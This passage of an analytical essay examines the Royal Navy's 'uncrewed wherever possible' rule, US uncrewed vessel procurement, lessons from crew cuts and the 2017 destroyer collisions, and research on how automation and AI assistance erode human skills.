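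The May 2026 shipbuilding plan calls for 47 medium vessels by 2031, at a cost of $3.11 billion. In late September the Navy announced it would buy 30, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, 2026). All three companies had completed tests at sea, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). Saronic's Marauder is the same length as the Defiant, and MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) describes it as designed for autonomous operation from the keel up.

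Serco is not one of the three. The marketplace required vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, and the Defiant has only come close to 20. Serco has been developing a larger version called the Dauntless. The Navy has planned to take over the Defiant and use it to test equipment and tactics, so the ship may influence the new fleet more through those tests than through copies of its hull.

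How people will command these vessels is still unsettled. In The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), the commentator Josh Richards argues that a 2,500-mile voyage proves only an engineering capability. He wants the Navy to sail the vessels repeatedly alongside destroyers and Marines, partly to learn how commanders can use them when communications degrade.

Members of Congress are putting conflicting pressures on the Navy. At the April hearing, a senator complained that some admirals were opposing innovation (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2026). Defense Daily reports that the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would restrict deliveries of uncrewed vessels until the Navy has a strategy and a concept of operations for them. Senators made much the same demand in 2019.

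## The Royal Navy's rule of "uncrewed wherever possible"

DARPA's ban on people applied to one experimental ship, but Britain's Royal Navy has adopted a milder rule for its whole fleet. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the First Sea Lord and head of the service, announced it to arms manufacturers in September 2025 as "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary" (Jenkins, 2025, *First Sea Lord General Sir Gwyn Jenkins Speech at DSEI 2025*). Nine months later the Ministry of Defence dropped two planned classes of warship in favour of crewed control ships and uncrewed vessels.

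### From a speech to an investment plan

In the speech, Jenkins described a frigate hunting submarines in the North Atlantic alongside two uncrewed escorts. The escorts would use AI to work with the frigate and would add sensors, weapons and decoys. He still wanted a new destroyer, the Type 83, to replace the six Type 45s that protect the fleet from aircraft and missiles. He pictured it as a family of vessels "with crewed capabilities at their heart".

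Money was short while the Type 83 destroyer was still a concept. The ministry asked for an extra £28 billion for defence and got £15 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Reuters' *UK Scraps Plans To Replace Destroyers With Focus On Drone Warships* (2026) reports that John Healey resigned as defence secretary in June 2026 because he thought the government had not committed enough to keep Britain safe. At the end of that month the ministry, now under Dan Jarvis, announced the end of the Type 83.

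*The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) calls the old approach of buying a few large crewed ships "both unaffordable and not what the modern threat demands". It also drops the Type 32 frigate, which a previous government had announced in 2020. The navy lost little by this, because the Type 32 never had an agreed role, design or budget (Bahtić, 2026, *Type 32 frigate program scrapped as UK embraces hybrid navy concept*).

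The table shows the main vessels in the new plan.

| Vessel | Job | Crew aboard | Planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 26 frigate | Hunts submarines | Yes | 8, from the late 2020s |
| Type 31 frigate | General duties | Yes | 5, by the early 2030s |
| Common Combat Vessel | Controls uncrewed vessels | Yes | At least 6, from the early 2030s |
| Type 91 | Carries missiles | No | Prototype by 2030 |
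| Type 92 | Senses what is underwater | No | More to join in 2030–35 |
| Type 93 | Very large underwater drone | No | First ones by 2030 |
| Type 94 | Carries radar | No | From the early 2030s |

The plan includes 19 crewed frigates and control ships. The Navy currently has 11 frigates and destroyers, after retiring two more of its old Type 23 frigates in July and keeping only five (Singsit, 2026, *Royal Navy down to five frigates after axing of two more*). If all the planned ships arrive, the Navy will have more large crewed warships than it does today, despite the rule.

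The ministry has also budgeted more for crewed ships up to 2030, with £5.7 billion for the two types of crewed frigate and £1.5 billion for the hybrid fleet, including drones for the aircraft carriers. It plans to spend at least £32 billion on new maritime equipment of all kinds between 2030 and 2035, when most of the uncrewed vessels and all the control ships are due.

### What the study and the wargames measured

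The Navy supports its case for the new fleet with a study of possible force structures and a series of wargames. Willett reports in *Royal Navy sees hybrid shift as central to future force mix* that the study took account of tight money and a shortage of sailors. It divided naval work into six functions: sense, decide, effect (mostly hitting targets), connect, host and enable. A single destroyer performs nearly all of these, but the study pointed towards spreading them across crewed and uncrewed vessels.

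The way the study divided the work probably made this answer easier to reach. If analysts ask separately where to put the radar, the missiles and the commander, they have little reason to put them on the same ship unless connecting them is difficult. None of the six functions clearly includes override capacity. "Decide" comes closest, but it covers only formal authority. Willett does not describe how the study scored the alternatives, so outsiders cannot tell whether a force with more crewed ships scored nearly as well.

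In late March 2026 the Navy held its first service-wide wargame of the hybrid fleet at Southwick Park, near Portsmouth. A month later, Jenkins said in *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI* that the chances of mission success had risen notably and that missile capacity had tripled, to the level needed to win in the North Atlantic. He did not describe the enemy, the number of moves or how the players judged the fighting. Neither he nor Willett mentioned AI in connection with the wargame or the study.

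The threefold rise in missile capacity is less impressive than it sounds. If a frigate carries 48 missiles and the Navy adds two escorts with 48 each, the group has three times as many missiles before the wargame begins. A wargame can test whether those missiles would reach the right targets, but Jenkins gave no figure for that. He measured "combat mass" by weapons and sensors, so a fleet with more of them was bound to score well.

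When Jenkins repeated the claim in May, UK Defence Journal reported that he was comparing the hybrid fleet with the current one. The current fleet is unusually small, and almost any new fleet would beat it. Ministers choosing what to buy needed to know how the hybrid fleet would compare with the best crewed fleet that the same money and number of sailors could provide. The study may have included that comparison, but the published wargame results do not.

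The big wargame also came six months after Jenkins announced the rule. He had promised a "war-gamed" plan for readiness within 100 days of his September speech, so smaller games may have come before it, but the game he described in April tested a fleet that already followed the rule.

In an interview that UK Defence Journal published in August, Jenkins said that later games showed "time and again" that the Navy still needed conventional warships, only further back and in a slightly different role. Jenkins, the head of the service, had spent a year promoting uncrewed ships, so this less convenient result is some evidence that the games were a real test.

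### Where the rule puts the burden of proof

Under the rule, a planner who wants an uncrewed vessel needs to show only that it could do the job, while an officer who wants a crew has to show that the job cannot be done without one. Taken literally, the rule gives uncrewed vessels the many jobs that they could do but that a crewed vessel would do better.

The opposite default would be "crewed wherever possible; uncrewed only where necessary". The table applies both to a few jobs.

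| Job | "Uncrewed wherever possible" | "Crewed wherever possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a minefield | Uncrewed | Crewed, because sailors have long done it |
| Carrying extra missiles | Uncrewed, if the launcher works without sailors | Crewed |
| Boarding a suspicious merchant ship | Crewed | Crewed |
| Lying on the seabed for months to listen for submarines | Uncrewed | Uncrewed |

The two defaults give different answers only for the first two jobs, which either kind of system could do. Each of the last two can be done by only one kind. The opposite default gives a bad answer for the minefield, since it would risk sailors' lives merely because they can do the work. Neither default requires planners to judge which option is better. A planner with time to compare the options properly hardly needs a default, but a ministry short of money and staff will often fall back on one.

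Judging crews one job at a time also undervalues them. Forces News' *1SL bets on Hybrid Navy* covers Professor David Blagden's evidence to Parliament's Defence Committee in April 2026, in which he pointed out that crewed minehunters can also act as patrol ships, while uncrewed minehunting systems cannot. A crew of 40 might hunt mines, patrol, rescue people from the water and take the wheel when the computer fails. A drone could hunt the mines, an aircraft could patrol, a lifeboat could rescue people and a second computer could back up the first. Under the rule, the Navy would remove the crew because none of these jobs strictly requires it, even if the crew was the cheapest way of doing all four.

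The rule also leaves out optionally crewed ships. A missile vessel with a few bunks and a steering position would usually sail without a crew, and the rule gives no guidance on whether someone must prove that the bunks are necessary.

Jenkins can reasonably defend the rule on the grounds that naval officers build their careers on commanding crewed ships, so they will tend to find good reasons for keeping them. He told a conference in Paris that military organisations tend to be cautious and wait for technology to mature, which is fine unless they have to fight an enemy that did not wait. If the Navy is biased towards crewed ships, a rule favouring uncrewed ones may produce a fairly balanced result. The plan includes 19 crewed ships, which suggests that their supporters can still win the argument. But making that argument requires people who know what a crew adds, and there may be fewer of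 them in twenty years, when the Navy decides what should follow the control ships.

### How the new fleet would fire a missile

On a Type 45, the radar, the commander and the missiles are all on one ship. *The Bridge to the Hybrid Navy* (Gough, 2026) describes how the new system might split them up. The radar on a Type 94 would detect an incoming missile, a commander on a Common Combat Vessel tens of miles away would decide to shoot it down, and a Type 91 in a third location would launch the defending missile.

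The commander still has formal authority over every shot but now depends on two links to use it, one to the radar vessel for information and one to the missile vessel to order or stop a shot. Gough notes that the Navy still has to decide how much authority each vessel keeps when the network fails.

If a Type 91 fires only when ordered, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. People keep control of its weapons, but the fleet loses those missiles in the middle of an attack. If the vessel may fire by itself, the fleet keeps its missiles when the link is jammed, but people can no longer stop it from firing. Blagden described the same dilemma to the committee, saying that autonomous vessels make escalation hard to control, while remote-controlled ones are open to jamming and interception. He added that a fleet run from a few key points is brittle, because the enemy has a strong reason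 to attack those points.

At least six control ships would give the Navy some spares, but some ships would always be in port for repairs or training, leaving two or three on duty. Losing one of those could leave several loaded missile vessels without anyone nearby to direct them.

In September 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard said the government was still working with the military's maritime regulator on the rules for such vessels (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). This would be a good time, before builders start on the hulls, to require a tested way to stop or recall an uncrewed ship.

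### A squadron as large as a frigate's crew

On 5 November 2026 the Navy commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron in Portsmouth. Bahtic (2026) reports in *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape* that the squadron has around 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate. They work in two watches so they can operate day and night. At the ceremony, a control hub directed two types of small uncrewed boat around the harbour.

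The squadron takes over from a trial project that had bought 20 boats. If it had only those boats, it would have nine people for each. The squadron also develops tactics and introduces new types of vessel, so it should have fewer people per boat as the fleet grows. For now, the Navy has mostly moved people from ships to a control room.

From there, as with the Defiant, they can redirect a boat only while the link works, and they cannot repair the boat at sea. These limits matter much more for a missile ship in the Atlantic than for a small boat in Portsmouth harbour.

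Recruitment is one of the Navy's reasons for wanting smaller crews. In April 2026 the Navy and the Royal Marines had 32,520 regular personnel, about 350 (1.1 per cent) more than a year earlier. Gough reports Jenkins as saying that an earlier version of the Type 83 would have been ten metres longer and a couple of thousand tonnes heavier than the ship it replaced, and would have needed another hundred people. Six such destroyers would have needed 600 more people, or about 20 months of growth at the latest rate. That is a real burden, but deliveries would have taken years, so recruitment alone does not seem to rule out a crewed destroyer. Jenkins had also been considering smaller destroyers. Scott (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, describes the Type 83 as one version of a possible family of escorts with minimal crews.

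### Cost and survival

Jenkins said in his September speech that the escorts were "not complex vessels" because they had no crew, and that they would be easy to build in large numbers. In later remarks reported by Gough, he was more guarded and listed several hard problems: navigation that obeys the rules of the sea, data networks that keep working in difficult conditions, and equipment reliable enough to do without sailors to repair it. Like the Defiant, the escorts would have simpler hulls but need more reliable machinery.

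Thomas (2026), in *Exposing the flaw in the UK's Type 91 drone ships*, reports that the ministry has been asking industry about the missile launcher the Type 91 needs, and that a suitable one may not yet be available.

Blagden doubts that the savings will last. A large, complicated uncrewed vessel is in effect a small warship. If it breaks down at sea, the Navy must divert a crewed ship to help it or abandon it. After a few such breakdowns, it may no longer look cheap. The Navy has reason to want cheaper ships, but it cannot know how much it will save until it has operated these vessels for a few years.

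In *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*, Lee objects that drones cannot replace a destroyer's large missile magazines, its command facilities or its protection of aircraft carriers, and that the Common Combat Vessel lacks a destroyer's firepower. This fairly describes the Common Combat Vessel, the control ship, on its own. The Navy answers that the Type 91 will carry the extra missiles, which makes the missing launcher even more important.

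Jenkins's best argument is that warships will soon be unable to fight or survive without uncrewed support. He bases this on Ukraine, which has hardly any navy yet has destroyed or disabled a third of Russia's Black Sea fleet, mainly with uncrewed vessels and long-range strikes. In an interview quoted by UK Defence Journal, he said that a navy that fails to adapt "will probably lose" to one that has. He also cautioned that the Atlantic is very different from the Black Sea, where distances are short and the water is fairly calm. In May he went further and said that the Navy had no choice but to adapt, according to Naval News' *First Sea Lord insists no alternative to Hybrid Navy* (2026).

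This is a convincing case for buying uncrewed vessels, but not for a rule that favours them before anyone has compared the designs.

Blagden also thinks uncrewed ships are a weaker deterrent, because an enemy who sinks one kills nobody and so risks less retaliation. Russia could hire merchant ships to run them down in the Atlantic, or capture one and study its secrets. But the lower stakes help political control, because a prime minister who has lost a machine rather than 180 sailors faces less pressure to hit back at once and has more time to find out what happened.

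### What a later government could undo

Jenkins, who plans to leave in 2029, intends his changes to "outlast my time as First Sea Lord, because they must". The plan has already outlasted the government that published it. Allison (2026) reports in *Ministers restate plan for combined force of 13 Type 26 frigates* that ministers restated the figures for the crewed frigates in October. Whether lock-in will make the plan hard to reverse depends on which part a later government wants to change.

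| Choice | Could a government undo it by 2031? | By 2041? |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Type 23 frigates | No, they have served far beyond their planned lives | New frigates should have replaced them |
| Cancelling the Type 83 | It could restart the design but would not have a ship | Yes, perhaps after a gap without destroyers |
| Retiring the Type 45 destroyers | Yes, by paying to extend their service | No, unless it extended them in time |
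| Relying on uncrewed missile and radar vessels | Yes, because few will exist | Only in part, because the control ships need them |
| Training fewer people to run a destroyer | Mostly, while Type 45 crews are still serving | Slowly, because commanders take many years to train |

Several features of the plan make it easier to change course. The ministry has left some of its spending for 2030–35 unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. It must also report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027. The control ships have crews, so shipyards will keep building crewed warships and should retain the skills needed to build a destroyer. That would change if a government later cancelled the control ships as well.

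People may be harder to replace than shipyards. To command a destroyer in 2041 with fifteen years' experience, an officer has to join in 2026 and have suitable ships to learn on in the meantime.

Wills (2026) is more pessimistic in *2026 and All That*. He calls the hybrid fleet "still-unproven" and compares the decision with earlier defence reviews in which British governments gave up ships in the hope of something better. After the 1957 review, Britain scrapped its reserve battleships, while the United States kept its own in storage. In 1966 ministers cancelled a new aircraft carrier and planned to retire the old ones by 1975. The next government kept one of them, HMS Ark Royal, in service, but only until 1979. Wills warns that a navy can decline in small steps until the decline suddenly becomes irreversible.

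"Irreversible" is a little strong for the carriers, because Britain eventually built large ones again. But the first, HMS Queen Elizabeth, did not join the fleet until 2017, 38 years after Ark Royal retired. A government that had changed its mind within fifteen years would still have waited a long time for a new carrier.

Ministers might have to give up the option of building a new destroyer in time to replace the Type 45 before they know whether the uncrewed vessels work. The ministry began designing the control ship in 2026 and expects the first in the early 2030s, about six years later. If a new destroyer took equally long, which would be quick, the government would have to start on it by 2029 to have one when the first Type 45 retires in 2035, or by 2032 to have one before the last retires at the end of 2038. The first prototype missile vessel is due only by 2030, and the complete air-defence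 system some time after that.

The Navy is studying whether to keep the Type 45 destroyers in service longer, which Gough argues may be essential to making the new system work. The ships are receiving better engines, more missiles and a defence against ballistic missiles, but the last of the six will not be fully upgraded until autumn 2032, about three years before the first is due to retire. Five more years of service would move the two deadlines for starting a new destroyer to 2034 and 2037, when the Navy should have some experience of the uncrewed vessels.

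The argument against an extension is that old ships take money and sailors that the new fleet needs. The Navy has kept some Type 23s for twice as long as it planned, and Jenkins blames years of underinvestment for the Navy's readiness problems. Air Marshal Tim Jones told the Defence Committee in October that extending the Type 45s was "an option" but "not part of our plan", according to Fox and Lion's *UK Does Not Plan to Extend Type 45 Destroyers, MoD Tells MPs* (2026). The ministry does not expect a final decision until 2027–28. A sensible compromise might be to keep two or three destroyers in service until a Type 91 has fired its missiles on a commander's order and, in a separate trial, stopped when ordered to.

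## Smaller crews and fading skills, at sea and in the clinic

Britain's plan would leave the Royal Navy with fewer people who can run a destroyer. Starting in 2001, the US Navy cut the crews of its existing destroyers under an initiative called optimal manning. In 2010 it concluded that the cuts had harmed its ships' readiness and began to put sailors back, according to *Navy Force Structure* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The cuts did not involve AI. Officials chose the assumptions, and a computer program used them to calculate the number of sailors.

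### How a staffing model shrank the crew

Navy analysts visit a ship and list the work its crew must do at sea. A program called the Naval Manpower Requirements System then searches for the most efficient mix of people to do it. Budget officials decide how many of those positions to fund, and a personnel office fills as many as it can.

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes two ways the Navy cut crews. After trials on a cruiser and a destroyer, it reduced the work by merging several watch positions and dropping the lookouts on each side of the ship in ordinary conditions at sea. Officials also changed the formula for calculating crew sizes. In February 2002 they told analysts to assume a working week of 70 hours instead of 67. They lowered the allowance for fatigue, delays and interruptions from 20 per cent to between 2 and 8 per cent, and halved the allowance for fetching and returning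 tools and manuals.

Changes like these can cut many jobs from a crew. Suppose a department has 1,000 hours of work a week. The old allowance for delays raises this to 1,200 hours, which takes 18 sailors working 67 hours each. With a 5 per cent allowance and a 70-hour week, the total is 1,050 hours, which takes 15 sailors. The department loses three sailors but still has the same amount of work.

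Officials told GAO they had changed the standards to lower the requirement to the number of positions already funded. They said the model's crew sizes must be too large, since ships had long managed with fewer sailors. They also cited a study that favoured a longer working week, but it covered a single ship and included a warning against applying its results to others.

| Enlisted sailors on an average destroyer | 2001 | 2009 |
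|---|---|---|
| Required by the model | 324 | 259 |
| Funded | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned | 290 | 240 |

In 2001 the average destroyer had 90 per cent of the enlisted sailors it required. By 2009 it had 50 fewer enlisted sailors but 93 per cent of the number required, because that number had fallen too. Staffing therefore looked slightly better by that measure.

The model also left out work in port, because the Navy assumed there was always more to do at sea. Senior sailors on the 11 ships GAO visited said port work was growing because they had more guard duty against terrorism and the repair shops on shore had shrunk. GAO (2017) reported that a Navy study later found sailors working up to 20 hours a week more than planned.

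Meanwhile the Navy was cutting training. In January 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with six computer discs, which they worked through aboard their first ship. This change and shorter classes saved about $50 million a year. Ships' leaders told GAO that people taught by computer needed more teaching on the job, but that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them.

The damage is hard to measure. GAO found no clear trend in serious accidents from 2001 to 2009. Inspectors declared one cruiser or destroyer unfit for sustained combat in 59 inspections between 2003 and 2007, and six in 26 inspections over the next two years, but GAO thought these numbers too small to prove a decline. Crews said they now needed outside help to prepare for inspections, so the results may have overstated the ships' readiness. By 2015 higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on pay,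 but GAO did not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of longer deployments and other causes.

### The Littoral Combat Ship runs out of bunks

The Navy could put sailors back on a destroyer built for more than 300 people, but it had less room to do so on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small coastal warship designed for a tiny crew. Under the plan described in GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), a core crew of 40 would run the ship, and another 15 to 20 sailors would operate whichever set of equipment it carried, such as gear for hunting submarines. By comparison, a frigate had about 170 sailors. Contractors would fly in to do most of the routine maintenance, and the crew would not train at sea or have administrative staff aboard.

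The Navy set the maximum core crew at 50 in 2003, years before the first of these ships sailed. That June, GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) found that four new ship programmes varied widely in their crew-reduction goals and in how carefully they designed the ship around its crew.

In 2012 four internal Navy reports, two of them on wargames, warned that crews would be too small and too tired. The wargames exposed a gap, as Ambler and colleagues want such games to do, but the Navy had already built the first ships. It added ten sailors to the USS Freedom before sending it to Singapore in 2013, and soon made a crew of 50 the standard. That 25 per cent increase required only some extra bunks, but going beyond 50 would have required "significant design changes", according to GAO.

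Admiral Tom Copeman, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in Maritime Professional's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* that the designers meant the littoral combat ship's automation to reduce the crew's work. Some of it did not work as expected on the first ship, though the Navy fixed some of the problems on later ones.

Even with ten more people, the Freedom's sailors slept about six hours a day, no more than the crews of 40 in earlier studies. The Navy's standard was eight. Officials replied that sailors do not expect eight hours at sea and may prefer some time off to more sleep. But the sailors told GAO they lost the most sleep when major equipment broke down, which suggests they weren't choosing to stay up.

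The ship kept going partly because the crew had help that the plan left out. Engineers sent to maintain the boats in the surface-warfare equipment worked on the ship's own engines. The submarine-hunting team would have had no engineers to lend. Contractors also sailed with the ship, and engineering sailors said it would not have got under way without them. Yet Navy analysts based their calculation of the permanent crew on the original plan, in which the two groups of sailors worked separately, so they missed much of the work that visitors were doing.

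GAO estimated that one of these ships cost about as much per year as larger ships with bigger crews, such as frigates, and possibly more. The Defense Department objected that the figures for different ships were not comparable. By July 2014 the Navy had accepted four of the ships and ordered 20 more, while it was still testing whether such small crews could run them.

### The collisions of 2017

At about half past one in the morning on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy shipping lane off Japan at 22 knots. The container ship ACX Crystal was approaching from its right, so the rules of the sea required the Fitzgerald to keep clear. Neither ship radioed the other. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) says that sailors in the combat information centre, who were supposed to track nearby ships, did not know the Crystal was there.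 When the officer in charge on the bridge finally ordered a turn, the officer who should have passed on the order froze. A third sailor turned the rudder 30 seconds before the collision, which killed seven sailors.

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, the National Transportation Safety Board chiefly blamed the Fitzgerald's bridge team for acting too late. It also cited poor communication and planning, the Navy's weak oversight of schedules, training and fatigue, and mistakes by the Crystal's watch officer.

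Nine weeks later, before dawn on 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch-screen console. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor, at a station called the lee helm, to take over the speed.

During the change, someone accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman found he could not steer and announced that the steering had failed. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. Someone had also unlinked the controls for the two propellers, and the lee helmsman, who did not realise this, slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept driving the ship at 20 knots and swung it left, towards the tanker. In the last two minutes the crew passed the steering between stations four times. They regained control about three minutes after the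 alarm, too late to avoid hitting the tanker, and ten sailors died.

The steering had worked throughout. According to NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing the console's emergency override button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision, but nobody pressed it. The U.S. Navy found that no one on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console in a steering failure. The crew had the formal authority and the equipment to regain control, but they lacked the skill and did not know which station was steering.

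In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB named poor Navy oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to poor training and procedures. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made errors more likely and that the lee helmsman was acutely tired. More manual control is not always safer. The crew was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring steering control by accident. The NTSB recommended that these destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

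Three of the people on the McCain's bridge, including the lee helmsman, came from the cruiser USS Antietam. They had joined the McCain to gain time at sea during the Antietam's repairs. The Navy's records listed two of them as qualified on the day they arrived, without new tests. The *Comprehensive Review* notes that delays in modernising bridges had left even ships of the same class with different equipment and layouts.

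The NTSB's lists of causes do not include crew size. The Fitzgerald had 315 people on board, about as many as a destroyer had before the cuts. The *Comprehensive Review* puts more weight on the number of missions given to ships based in Japan, which left their crews too little time to train. GAO found in 2017 that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired. The review also cites a 2009 report that blamed a decline in readiness on the combined effect of efficiency measures, including smaller crews, a longer working week and shorter courses for new officers.

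GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) goes further and says that crewing shortfalls contributed to the collisions. That is plausible, since an understaffed ship has more tired sailors and less time to teach them, but neither investigation showed that a larger crew would have prevented either collision.

### Physical throttles and crews since then

After the collisions, the Navy surveyed its sailors, who overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens. A sailor can feel a lever's position, and two levers side by side make it easier to notice that the propellers are running at different speeds. Task & Purpose reported in 2019 that the Navy would start installing physical throttles on destroyers with the McCain's type of console in the summer of 2020.

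Refitting a fleet is slow, though. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from the Fitzgerald practising on the new controls in a Philadelphia laboratory in May 2023. They did not expect to use the controls aboard ship until 2024, seven years after the collision. By 2025 the Navy was also introducing new steering software. Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, reports that the first destroyer crew to receive the software trained at the same laboratory on a copy of the bridge, where instructors can simulate faults.

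The Navy also changed its staffing model in January 2019, revising the working week and beginning to count work in port. The requirement for a destroyer rose by 32 people, or about 10 per cent. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the average shortfall of enlisted sailors, measured against requirements, had grown from 8 per cent in October 2016 to 15 per cent in September 2020. Some of that growth may reflect the higher requirements, which widen the shortfall even on a ship that loses no sailors. In GAO's 2020 survey, an estimated 67 per cent of officers in key watch positions had slept five hours or less a day on their latest deployment.

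Another GAO report, *Navy Readiness* (September 2024), found that the Navy still did not fill every required position and that sailor shortages hindered maintenance. In April 2024, GAO auditors had found that the Navy's data on whether crews had the right skills and experience were not reliable enough. The Navy therefore has trouble telling how much of its override capacity it has lost.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

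Sailors on the McCain had never properly learned their console. People who once knew a job well can also lose their skills. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants.

1. Designers automate a job because they think people do it slowly or unreliably.
2. They cannot automate all of it, so they leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
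3. People keep a skill by using it, so those who only watch get worse at the job.
4. Taking over also requires a picture of what is happening. Someone who has been doing the work already has one, while someone who has been watching needs time to form it.
5. The machine usually fails when something unusual has happened, so people take over just when the job is hardest.

People get less practice as machines become more reliable, so the best automated systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also pointed out that people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

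She also saw a problem that would take longer to appear. The first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and relied on what they had learned then, but their successors would never have that experience.

Most of this is reasoning from what psychologists knew in 1983, and it does not establish how much skill people lose, how quickly they lose it, or whether they regain it. Later studies have tested parts of it.

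### Endoscopists with and without AI

One much-discussed test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around a suspected growth. Doctors judge their performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues published their study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent after AI was introduced, or about 60 fewer patients per thousand. The fall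 remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed between the seasons. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their success rate. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when they use the software, so the Polish doctors may have picked up a habit of waiting for the software's box, which should be easier to correct than a loss of knowledge.

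A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), used a different design. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

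| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, with AI in use for other patients |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than at the start. Three of the experienced doctors did worse and three did better. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the researchers could not show that the gain lasted. Some of these inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the final phase.

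Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether. But the AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even when they had it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it and had nothing to recover from. Okumura and colleagues (2026) also found that unassisted detection rates did not fall after doctors began using AI, but they followed the doctors for three years, long enough for them to have improved for other reasons.

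So the Polish result is a warning that nobody has firmly confirmed. Even a temporary loss of skill matters to a patient whose doctor is without the software that day.

### What pilots lose and what learners never gain

Airline pilots have lived with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required reasoning. Without a moving map, some lost track of where the aircraft was, chose the wrong next navigation step or failed to recognise a broken instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

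The study was small, and the researchers had no record of how well the same pilots had flown before they got used to automation. But its main result agrees with a 1998 review of many experiments, in which the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones. This threatens override capacity, because a sailor who boards a drifting ship may remember how to turn the wheel but struggle to work out where the ship is, what has failed and which way to turn.

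Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied programmers who were learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference may have been chance.

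How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who asked it to explain things scored well, while those who let it write the code scored badly. But people chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also measured what people knew that day, not what they would know in a year. Still, the result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI that writes code.

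Two other studies give similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached major contests. Those contests ban AI, so the people who reach them have probably used it to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

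AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies. They compared only six doctors, using existing records.

### Rusty experts and missing beginners

An organisation can lose a skill because its trained people get out of practice or because it stops training new ones. The first problem is easier to fix, because a rusty pilot can often relearn the job quickly and may know that he or she needs to. The Norwegian doctors went back to unaided work without a measurable loss.

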